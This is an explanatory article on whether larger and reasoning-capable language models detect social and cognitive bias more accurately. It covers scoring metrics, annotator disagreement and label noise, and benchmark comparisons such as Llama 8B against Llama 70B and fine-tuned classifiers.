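# Whether larger language models with stronger reasoning detect bias more accurately

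## What bias detection asks of a model and how its errors are counted

Bias detection is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a bias. The bias may be social, meaning prejudice or stereotyping about people as members of a group, or cognitive, meaning a systematic error of judgement such as clinging to a first guess. Large language models do a growing share of this work. Social scientists use them to label stance, ideology and hate speech in collections too large to label by hand, a practice that Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested on 18 tasks in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. Developers can also use them to audit the web text that trains other models, which laws such as the EU's AI Act push companies to check for bias. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this use in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*.

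In the simplest set-up, the model receives a text with an instruction and returns a label, "biased" or "not biased". An evaluator compares that label with the gold label, the answer a benchmark treats as correct, which is usually the majority vote of human annotators. A mismatch counts as an error even when the annotators disagreed with each other. Such disagreement is common and limits how accurately evaluators can measure error.

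### Detecting, showing and predicting bias

Research on "bias and language models" covers three different abilities, and people often quote results about one as if they were about another. A puzzle from Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, helps to distinguish them. The solver must choose between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is the better choice, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second sounds better. Anyone who picks the second shows framing bias.

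A model *shows* the bias if it picks the second surgeon when asked to choose. It *detects* the bias if it reads a letter in which a patient explains, "I went with the one who has an 83% success rate", and flags the reasoning as faulty. It *predicts* the bias if it correctly estimates how many patients would choose the second surgeon.

Knipper and colleagues measured the first of these. They put 220 such scenarios, in many variations, to 45 models and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, depending on the model. Larger models tended to do better. For prediction the pattern looks different: Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make choices in a chatbot conversation, then asked models to predict each person's choice from the dialogue and some demographic facts.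 The GPT-4 family predicted people better than the newer GPT-5. (Pilli and Nallur also checked the pattern across the whole sample, because a model that always guesses the biased option can score well on individuals while getting the population wrong.)

Neither result shows how well a model detects bias. A model might avoid the stereotype in the surgeon puzzle and still overlook the flaw in the letter. Evidence on detection is also scarcer than the size of the literature suggests, because most bias benchmarks test what models generate. Majumdar and colleagues had to convert several of these benchmarks. They took sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether models prefer stereotypes, and asked models to classify those sentences. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, distinguish models as subjects of bias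 from models as judges of it, and add that a judge can bring its own social bias to the task.

### What a reader has to infer

Bias detection includes several tasks that differ widely in difficulty. The easiest case is a slur. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) illustrates explicit hate with a tweet that threatens someone with dismemberment and calls them a racist slur. A reader needs to know little more than the word, but must still infer that the writer is using it against someone. People also quote slurs to condemn them, and members of a group reclaim slurs for themselves, so a detector that only matches words against a list will flag both.

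An implied stereotype contains no offensive word. The standard example, from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The reader has to notice the assumption that hiring more women means lowering standards, and then infer the claim behind it, that women are less qualified. Sap and colleagues found that the language models of 2019 could often tell that a post was offensive but were poor at writing out the implied claim. Some implications also depend on history. ElSherief and colleagues cite the American political strategist Lee Atwater, who described how racist appeals moved from slurs to abstractions such as "states' rights".

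Detecting news slant requires knowing what the writer could have written instead. In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) annotated 300 articles in sets of three, each set covering the same event for different outlets. One Fox News article says that Democratic candidates "wasted no time" in demanding the release of the Mueller report. This is lexical bias, or bias by word choice, and a reader can spot it by trying a neutral phrase in its place. The same article mentions that some candidates used petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. The wording is neutral, and the detail would be ordinary background in an article about campaigning, but in a story about the report it makes the candidates look opportunistic. Fan and colleagues call this informational bias, and it made up 72% of the biased passages they marked. To decide whether a detail was relevant or slanted, their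 annotators checked whether the other outlets had included it, which a model given only a single sentence cannot do.

To detect a cognitive bias, the reader has to judge an argument. *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Lemieux, Behr and colleagues, 2025) defines confirmation bias as seeking and recalling information that fits an existing belief while dismissing what contradicts it. One of Knipper and colleagues' scenarios can be turned into a text: "I have a fever and a sore throat, so it's flu, and I'm asking for flu medicine." The sentence looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the doctor had raised the possibility of strep throat. The evidence that the writer ignored may be missing from the text. Other faults, such as circular reasoning, are easier to see because the text itself shows the conclusion being used as its own support.

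### What "stronger" means

A model can be stronger in at least two ways. The first is scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) or the amount of computation used in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Companies with closed models rarely publish these figures, so researchers use the vendor's size tiers instead, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

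The second is reasoning. A model may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, often just because the prompt asks for them. A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to do this at length without being asked. Scale and reasoning can vary separately, since a small model can reason at length and a large one can answer at once. Many models have a setting for how much they reason, so a score applies to a model at a particular setting. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Google models at low reasoning effort. They switched reasoning off for Kimi K2.6 after it had used up its text allowance on reasoning and returned many empty answers. Their results are therefore a good guide to how current models perform with little or no reasoning, but not to how much long reasoning adds. Comparing an old model with a new one is an even worse way to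 measure that, because size, training data and reasoning have usually all changed.

Results also depend on how the model is used. In zero-shot use, the model gets instructions but no labelled examples. A fine-tuned classifier is a model, often a small one, that has had further training on labelled examples of the task. This gives it a large advantage, because it learns what that dataset's annotators count as biased, while a zero-shot model has to infer this from the prompt. On Ibrahim and Zaki's implicit-hate task, the best zero-shot model of 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.7, while RoBERTa-large, a far smaller and older model, had reached 62.5 in 2023 after fine-tuning. On misinformation, however, the best zero-shot model was ahead, by 83.9 to 81.6.

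### Counting the errors

Those scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100. To see what this means, suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are biased according to the gold labels. A detector finds 90 of these and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 neutral sentences and correctly leaves the other 810 unflagged.

- Recall is the share of biased sentences that the detector finds: 90 / 100 = 0.90. The rest, 0.10, is the false negative rate.
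- The false positive rate is the share of neutral sentences that it wrongly flags: 90 / 900 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 90 / 180 = 0.50.
- Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right: (90 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.90.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the biased class this gives 0.64.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. For the neutral class, precision is 810 / 820 and recall 810 / 900, so F1 is 0.94. The average of 0.64 and 0.94 is about 0.79.

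The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision because both depend on the same 90 neutral sentences wrongly flagged as biased. The false positive rate is the share of all neutral sentences that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged sentences that are actually biased. A detector can therefore flag only one neutral sentence in ten and still be wrong about half of the sentences it flags.

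Accuracy does not show this. A program that never flags anything would also have an accuracy of 0.90, because it would be right about the 900 neutral sentences. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.47, because its F1 for the biased class is zero. This is the usual argument for reporting macro-F1.

(One annoyance is that two formulas go by the name. The other takes the average precision and average recall over the classes first and then combines them, which would give our detector 0.81. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the second version can flatter a detector that leans heavily towards one label, and recommend the first.)

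If the mix of biased and neutral sentences changes, the same detector still finds 90% of the biased ones and wrongly flags 10% of the neutral ones.

| Biased sentences per 1,000 | Found | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Precision | F1 (biased class) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 7 | about 6 | about 99 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

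The detector looks excellent on every measure when half of the sentences are biased, but when only 7 in 1,000 are biased, about 94 of every 100 flags from the same detector are false. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, works out which measures depend on how common each class is. Recall and the false positive rate do not, because each is calculated only from sentences that truly belong to one class. Precision does, and so do F1 and macro-F1, which are calculated from it. A macro-F1 of 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.79 on another could therefore come from equally good detectors.

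This matters because most benchmarks don't resemble ordinary text. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) picked news sentences on controversial topics to get plenty of biased ones, and 49% of the sentences in their dataset were biased. In Sap and colleagues' collection, annotators marked 45% of posts as offensive, while an estimated under 4% of online content is toxic. The builders had good reason to do this, since a random sample would have given them very little bias to study.

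In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, which is the basis for the last row of the table. They scored detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The mean score was 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The rarity of hateful tweets probably explains much of that drop, but not all of it. Many of the tweets that the detectors ranked as most hateful were merely rude, and the groups that people attack on an ordinary day differ from those that academic datasets focus on.

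Scores can also make a model that flags too much look accurate. About 70% of the items in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark are biased, so a program that flags everything would get an F1 of roughly 0.82 for the biased class. Llama 3.1 70B, used zero-shot, got 0.83, but it missed 15% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 53% of the neutral ones. On our 1,000 sentences with 100 biased, those rates would mean about 85 correct flags and 474 false ones.

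F1 also treats a missed biased sentence and a wrongly flagged neutral one as equally bad, although they harm different people. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of hate-speech moderation, notes that false positives can suppress legitimate speech, including replies that argue against hate and posts that merely mention an identity, while false negatives leave the targeted communities exposed. A developer can often reduce one kind of error and increase the other just by changing how readily the detector flags text, without making it better at telling biased texts from neutral ones. A higher macro-F1 for a larger model, or for one that reasons first, is therefore only a partial answer without knowing which of these errors fell and on which tasks.

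## How disputed labels limit the error that can be measured

Gold labels are often decided by a small, close vote. *Latent Hatred* had three crowd workers label each tweet as "explicit hate", "implicit hate" or "not hate". At least two of them agreed on 95.3% of tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. About half of the tweets therefore got their gold label by a vote of two to one, and the label doesn't show that split.

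The finer labels in the same collection have even weaker support. Sorting implicit hate into six types, including irony, threats and white grievance, proved too subtle for crowd workers, so the researchers trained three assistants over seven practice batches. Once the assistants agreed moderately well, they divided up the remaining tweets, so only one person labeled each. Ibrahim and Zaki's implicit-hate task uses these six types as its classes.

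A small panel can also miss the majority view. Suppose 60% of the population would call a sentence biased. The majority of a random panel of three would vote "biased" about 65% of the time and "not biased" about 35% of the time. If a second random panel relabelled the sentence, the new gold label would differ from the first about 46% of the time.

### How far annotators agree

Raw percentages overstate agreement, because people who guess will sometimes match. Researchers therefore report statistics such as Fleiss' kappa (κ) and Krippendorff's alpha (α), which have roughly the form (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Sap and colleagues' collection, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. Chance alone would give about 50%, so α was 0.51. They agreed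 94% of the time on whether the writer belonged to the group the post mentioned, but α was only 0.17, because almost all answers were "no" and chance agreement was therefore high.

Recent data look similar. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 study, had annotators label tweets in several languages as "hate", "offensive" or "neutral".

| Source | Annotators | Judgement | Agreement |
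|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Crowd workers | Is the post offensive? | α = 0.51 |
| Sap and colleagues | Crowd workers | Does it target a group? | α = 0.48 |
| *Latent Hatred* | Three trained assistants | Which type of implicit hate? | κ = 0.61, later 0.55 |
| Spinde and colleagues | Eight trained students | Is the news sentence biased? | α = 0.39 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Annotators for each language | Hate, offensive or neutral? | κ = 0.50 (0.36 to 0.65 by language) |

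*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) found more agreement among annotators on implicit hate than on explicit hate. This may be because its guidelines explained implicit hate at greater length. Slurs may also have lowered agreement on explicit hate, because annotators often couldn't tell whether a writer was using one as an attack or reclaiming it.

Measured error also depends on who labels the sentences. Spinde and colleagues asked trained students to label 1,700 news sentences that crowd workers had already labelled. The crowd workers' α was 0.21, and their majority vote marked 60% of the sentences as biased, compared with 44% for the students. The crowd therefore labelled at least 16% of the sentences, or about 270, as biased when the students did not. A model that matched one set of labels perfectly would be marked wrong on hundreds of sentences when scored against the other.

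### A perfect model can score 0.90

Suppose for now that every sentence has a right answer, say the one that a very large and careful panel would give. In a task with two labels, let *a* be the model's true accuracy and η (eta) the share of gold labels that are wrong. Suppose also that the model is no more likely to err on a mislabelled sentence than on any other. The benchmark then marks the model correct in two situations:

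- The model and the label are both right, which happens in a share *a*(1 − η) of cases.
- The model and the label are both wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)η. With only two labels, they must then match.

Added together, these give

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − η) + (1 − *a*)η = η + *a*(1 − 2η).

With η = 0.10, a model whose true accuracy is 0.90 scores 0.82, and a perfect model scores 0.90.

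| Share of wrong labels (η) | Score if true accuracy is 0.90 | Score if true accuracy is 1.00 | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Wrong labels cap the measured score at 1 − η and multiply the differences between models' scores by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.10, if a model's true error falls from 10% to zero, its measured error falls only from 18% to 10%, so it appears to have eliminated fewer than half of its errors. Smaller improvements can be indistinguishable from sampling error. Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks have at most 500 items each. On a two-label test of that size, a score of 0.82 has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, while a real improvement from 0.90 to 0.94 would raise the measured score by only 3.2 points.

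Wrong labels distort the ranking of models less than the size of the gaps between them. As long as η is below one half, the more accurate model still has the higher expected score. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a version of this for any number of labels. They show that the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels is one minus the noise rate, and that a perfect classifier reaches it. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the text. That is hard to believe for bias, because annotators surely mislabel a subtle insinuation more often than a plain insult.

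Even if the assumption holds, the labels may be wrong more often for one class than for the other. Suppose 30% of truly biased sentences are labeled "not biased", while only 5% of neutral sentences are labeled "biased". Flagging a truly biased sentence then matches its label 70% of the time, and not flagging it matches 30% of the time, so the right answer scores on average only 0.4 points more than the wrong one. For a neutral sentence, the difference is 0.9 points. Correcting missed bias would therefore raise a model's measured score less than half as much, on average, as correcting the same number of false alarms.

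### When a model beats the ceiling

The formula fails if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. If *c* is the share of sentences on which both the model and the label are wrong, measured accuracy is *a* − η + 2*c*. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90, tested on labels with η = 0.10, scores 0.82 if its errors are independent of the label errors (*c* = 0.01) and 0.80 if the two never coincide. If the model errs on exactly the mislabelled sentences, it scores 1.00, higher than the 0.90 a perfect model would get.

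A model can learn such habits from training data. *Annotators vs. Tasks*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which a model performed better when researchers gave it the annotator's ID along with each item. The model could also recognise the most productive annotators from their work. Some of the lead that fine-tuned classifiers have over zero-shot models may come from copying annotators' mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The formula for independent errors implies this for any model that beats chance, but shared mistakes can push the measured score above the true figure.

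A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement rate between annotators is not the ceiling that people often take it to be. Two annotators who each make independent errors on 10% of items agree on only 82% of them, but a perfect model would agree with either one 90% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same thing in simulations. They trained a simple model on the noisy labels of two simulated annotators. The annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58, while the model's F1 against them averaged 0.67, because the model had learned the pattern underlying their labels despite the random errors. When the annotators had different thresholds, the model learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The advantage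 shrank when the annotators relied on information that the model didn't have. A detector that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

### Can reasoning models predict a split vote?

A model could estimate how annotators' votes will divide instead of guessing the winning label. A moderator could then send the disputed cases to a person. Reasoning might help, since a model that writes out its thoughts can consider several readings of a text. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* and found that whether reasoning helps depends on where it comes from.

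Ni and colleagues used three tasks: detecting hate speech, identifying emotions in social media posts, and judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. The emotion task had three parts, making five datasets in all. Every item had at least four human labels. From each dataset, they took 1,000 random items and another 200 highly disputed ones, on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the vote.

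The researchers compared three kinds of reasoning: an ordinary chat model that answers at once, the same model prompted to write a chain of thought first, and a reasoning model built on the same base. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions. R1 learned to reason through rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The researchers tested each kind of reasoning in five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The prompts contained either five example items or none. The models estimated the percentage of annotators who would say "yes" either by stating it or by answering ten times so that the researchers could count the answers. These options made 60 set-ups in total. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

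If *p* is the share of annotators who say "yes" and *q* is the model's estimate of it, the study's measures are:

- **Variance correlation**, the correlation across items between *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*). It is high if the model expects disagreement on the items where people do disagree.
- **Distributional alignment**, the average of |*p* − *q*|. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **F1 on the majority label**, the conventional score.

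A model can correctly predict how much people disagree while getting the majority answer wrong, as when 20% of people say "yes" and the model predicts that 80% will.

Stating a percentage worked far better than repeated answering, with a higher variance correlation in 95% of matched comparisons, so the main results use stated percentages. On the disputed items, the reasoning models had a smaller gap |*p* − *q*| than the chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Prompting a chat model to reason, by contrast, reduced its gap in 70% of comparisons. These are the average gaps over the five sizes, without example items:

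| Disputed items | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, prompted to reason | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse at predicting disagreement than chat models prompted to reason on all five datasets. They did better than chat models that answered immediately on four of the five, but with example items in the prompt, they did worse than those models on four of the five. So reasoning learned from training on checkable answers did worse than reasoning that came from a prompt, but this doesn't mean that reasoning in general makes predictions of disagreement worse.

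None of the averages in the table is good. A program that always answered "50%" would have a gap of at most 0.167 on these items, since every vote was between one third and two thirds. Answers near 50% therefore score well on the disputed set, and the reasoning models may do worse partly because they give such answers less often. On random items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons, which fits this explanation. They were no better, though, at identifying the items that people would dispute. For hate speech, the average variance correlation was 0.36 for both kinds of chat model and 0.37 for the reasoning models.

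Making the smaller reasoning models think for longer also rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues did this by replacing the marker that ends the models' thinking with the word "Wait". Larger size mostly improved the conventional score, F1 on the majority label, which rose with size in 87% of 30 settings. Variance correlation rose in 73%, and alignment on the disputed items in only 57%. On the negative-emotion dataset, larger models were significantly worse at predicting disagreement on the random items. Increasing size therefore improves predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of how much annotators disagree. Small classifiers trained on the full vote counts for a thousand or more items beat the best large model on most of the datasets.

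Rewarding one right answer would suppress minority readings. Suppose 60% of people read a post as hateful, and each training reward depends on matching one randomly chosen person. A model that labels the post hateful with probability *r* gets an average reward of 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.4 + 0.2*r*. This is highest at *r* = 1, so the best policy is to label the post hateful every time. Matching the population by doing so 60% of the time would lower the average reward from 0.60 to 0.52. The reward would favour the majority answer even if the minority had good reasons.

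But R1's training didn't reward judging hate speech, so the explanation holds only if a habit from mathematics and coding carried over. Ni and colleagues offer it as a possibility, and the models' reasoning gives it some support. They read 40 cases in which R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its chat counterpart, gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning concentrated on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's considered people with different backgrounds. For a post about "the left" stealing an election, for example, R1's reasoning was that the left is not a protected group, while V3's was that people on the left might take offence. The reasoning models also had higher F1 scores than the chat models when the prompt asked for the most likely label instead of a percentage, which is closer to what their training rewarded.

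The evidence covers only one family of reasoning models, and DeepSeek made four of the five by training existing models to imitate R1's output, not by applying the rewards to them directly. The models are also old, but later work has not overturned the findings. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tested a method in which a reasoning model writes several estimates of the vote and a second model scores the steps of each chain of thought to select the best one. This method helps in mathematics but did not work for disagreement. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), recent studies still find that the spread of models' labels only partly matches human disagreement.

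### Is disagreement noise or information?

The formula for the ceiling counts an outvoted annotator as wrong. People who build these datasets have long disagreed about whether that is fair.

One argument for treating disagreement as noise is that training reduces it. In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021), agreement (α) was 0.10 and 0.14 for workers from two crowdsourcing sites and 0.42 for two people who worked on media bias. Spinde and colleagues had their students explain their decisions in weekly discussions, and threw out one annotator's labels because the explanations weren't good enough. The crowd had marked more than twice as many words as biased as the students did. Many of the workers probably hadn't understood the task, so it is hard to see all those extra words as a valuable minority perspective. A detector also can't learn from labels that follow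 no consistent rule, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) concludes that some objectivity is necessary for this reason.

Higher agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are better. Training can raise agreement by clearing up misunderstandings, but also by teaching everyone the instructor's opinion. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for "perspectivism", which means keeping the individual labels instead of removing disagreement by a vote. On this view, an annotator from the group that a joke targets may notice something that two others miss, and outvoting that annotator makes the label worse.

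Some evidence suggests that the discarded votes are useful. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these "none". A model trained on the full split of votes found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on the majority label. The two models also had different training objectives, so the votes may not explain the whole gain. Still, the paper shows how majority voting can systematically hide the subtle cases that a stronger detector should find.

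In the same dataset, some disagreements can reflect what annotators believe and others can be slips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the label an annotator believes is correct from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. One way to tell these apart is to ask the same person the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues did this with existing data in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). If annotators depart from their usual answer a share *f* of the time, they will contradict themselves on 2*f*(1 − *f*) of repeated questions with two possible answers. Contradictions on 18% of repeats would mean that about 10% of labels are slips.

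Gordon and colleagues used such estimates to remove the slips from a large dataset of toxic comments, then compared detectors' predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. They scored the detectors by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Detectors had reached 0.95 against the majority labels, but a hypothetical detector that always predicted the majority label would score only 0.73 against the individual opinions. The same correction made little difference for ordinary image recognition. So some of the disagreement about toxicity is carelessness, but much of it is stable, and cleaner labelling won't remove it. Earlier work that Gordon and colleagues cite suggests that a written definition doesn't settle it either.

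This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it favours keeping the votes. But a platform must still delete a comment or leave it up. If 40% of users sincerely think a comment is harmless, they will all see its removal as an error, however good the model is. With a record of the split, the moderator would at least know which comments are disputed.

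## What a larger model gains in detecting social bias

Within a model family, a larger model tends to raise fewer false alarms and identify more accurately which group a text targets. The most direct evidence comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. However, the larger version missed slightly more biased texts, and much smaller fine-tuned models did better than both.

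### Twelve datasets and nine characteristics

The benchmark combines 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets. Five contain stereotypes (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias, StereoSet and WinoQueer), three link occupations to genders (BEC-Pro, WinoBias and Winogender), and four contain hateful or toxic posts (HateXplain, ImplicitHate, SBIC and ToxiGen). ImplicitHate comes from the paper *Latent Hatred*, and SBIC comes from Sap and colleagues.

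A detector has to identify whether a text is biased and which of nine characteristics it targets: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance. About 12% of the biased texts target more than one characteristic. A joke about Black women, for example, can target both race and gender.

Majumdar and colleagues set aside 47% of the texts for testing and dropped 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training texts. They then tried two approaches:

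- **Prompting.** The prompt contained a policy describing each kind of bias, with exceptions for texts that challenge a stereotype. Some prompts also had five or ten labelled examples, which a retrieval program chose for their similarity to the text. The models were the two Llamas, GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained for moderation.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the labelled texts. The results below come from the training runs that gave rarer labels extra weight.

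They scored the yes-or-no decision by F1 for the biased class. They scored the characteristics by the share of texts where the predicted set was exactly right, and by macro-F1, the average F1 over the nine characteristics.

### Llama 8B against Llama 70B

| | 8B, no examples | 70B, no examples | 8B, ten examples | 70B, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (biased class) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
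| Biased texts missed | 11% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Neutral texts wrongly flagged | 69% | 53% | 75% | 56% |
| Exactly the right characteristics | 5% | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Macro-F1 over characteristics | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Median time per text | 307 ms | 545 ms | 378 ms | 591 ms |

Model size hardly affects F1. About 74% of the texts in the test set are biased, so a program that flagged every text would get an F1 of 0.85. No model prompted without examples reached even that score.

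A fairer measure averages the share of biased texts and the share of neutral texts that a model classifies correctly. A model that flagged every text would score 50%. Without examples, the 8B model scores 60% and the 70B model scores 66%. With ten examples, they score 62% and 70%. All of that gain comes from fewer false alarms, and part of it could reflect a different threshold for flagging.

The gain in identifying the target is much larger. Without examples, the 8B model got an average of 1.8 of the nine characteristics wrong per text, while the 70B model got about 0.9 wrong. Most biased texts target only one characteristic, so the 8B model must often have named characteristics that the text didn't target.

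Even so, larger models were not always more accurate. With ten examples, GLM-4-9B named exactly the right characteristics for 78% of texts, ahead of Llama 70B (65%) and Qwen 72B (60%), and its macro-F1 matched Llama 70B's at 0.75. However, it also wrongly flagged 78% of neutral texts. Without examples, Qwen 72B had a macro-F1 of only 0.38, compared with 0.56 for a Llama model of almost the same size. That difference between families is nearly as big as the gain from making Llama about nine times larger.

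Majumdar and colleagues tested only one size of Qwen. In *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), which covers hate speech in Bengali, scores rose clearly with size among Qwen3 models but varied less among OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Two or three sizes are also too few to show how quickly the gains shrink, which researchers would estimate by fitting scaling laws.

### Results by dataset

Majumdar and colleagues report that Llama 70B beat the smaller models on most datasets. They broke down the scores for only some of the models, and Llama 8B was not among them. This table shows F1 for the biased class, and the prompts for the first two models included ten examples. WinoBias has two parts.

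| Dataset | Llama Guard 8B | Llama 70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| RedditBias | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| StereoSet | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| WinoQueer | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BEC-Pro | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| WinoBias, part 1 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| WinoBias, part 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Winogender | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
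| HateXplain | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ImplicitHate | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SBIC | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ToxiGen | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Llama 70B's near-perfect scores on ImplicitHate and SBIC show that it rarely misses implicit hate, but not whether it can tell implicit hate from harmless posts. In this benchmark, those two datasets and CrowS-Pairs contain only biased texts, so a model that flagged every text would score 1.00.

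On HateXplain and ToxiGen, which include neutral texts, the three models score within about two points of each other. They differ much more on stereotypes and occupations. WinoBias labels a sentence biased if it matches a gender stereotype about jobs and unbiased if it reverses one, so calling a secretary "she" could count as biased, but calling a carpenter "she" would not. Llama 70B did badly on WinoBias even though it can surely identify which jobs people associate with women and the prompt contained the rule. It may have had trouble identifying which person a pronoun referred to, or classifying such an ordinary sentence as biased.

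Llama Guard misses most stereotypes, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that moderation models transfer poorly to this task. But it flags far fewer neutral texts. With ten examples, the average of the share of stereotypes it catches and the share of neutral texts it correctly leaves unflagged is 73%, higher than Llama 70B's, even though its F1 is the lowest of any model. Which model looks better depends on how harmful a missed stereotype is compared with a false alarm.

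### Fine-tuning helps more than size

Without examples, Llama 70B scored 0.20 higher than Llama 8B in macro-F1 over the characteristics, and the gap grew to 0.29 with ten examples. Adding the ten examples raised the score by 0.10 for the 8B model, 0.19 for the 70B model and 0.25 for both GLM and Qwen. In this benchmark, size and examples helped by similar amounts, and the larger Llama gained more from the examples than the smaller one.

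The examples had to be similar to the text to help much. Ten random examples lowered the 8B model's macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.33 and raised the 70B model's only from 0.56 to 0.57. Similar examples therefore probably help more by showing how annotators labelled nearly identical text than by illustrating the task.

The fine-tuned models did even better. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.82 and averaged 81% on the two shares, compared with 0.75 and 70% for Llama 70B with ten examples. It took 13 ms per text, so a million texts, one at a time, would take under four hours, compared with almost seven days for Llama 70B. The researchers ran the prompted models through an API, so the hardware may differ. RoBERTa-large raised macro-F1 only to 0.85.

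Fine-tuned models had more trouble with texts that target two characteristics at once. RoBERTa-large's miss rate for texts about both gender and race differed by up to 37 percentage points from its rate for texts about only one. For Llama 70B with ten examples, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap suggests that the large model handled combinations more consistently, though not necessarily with fewer misses.

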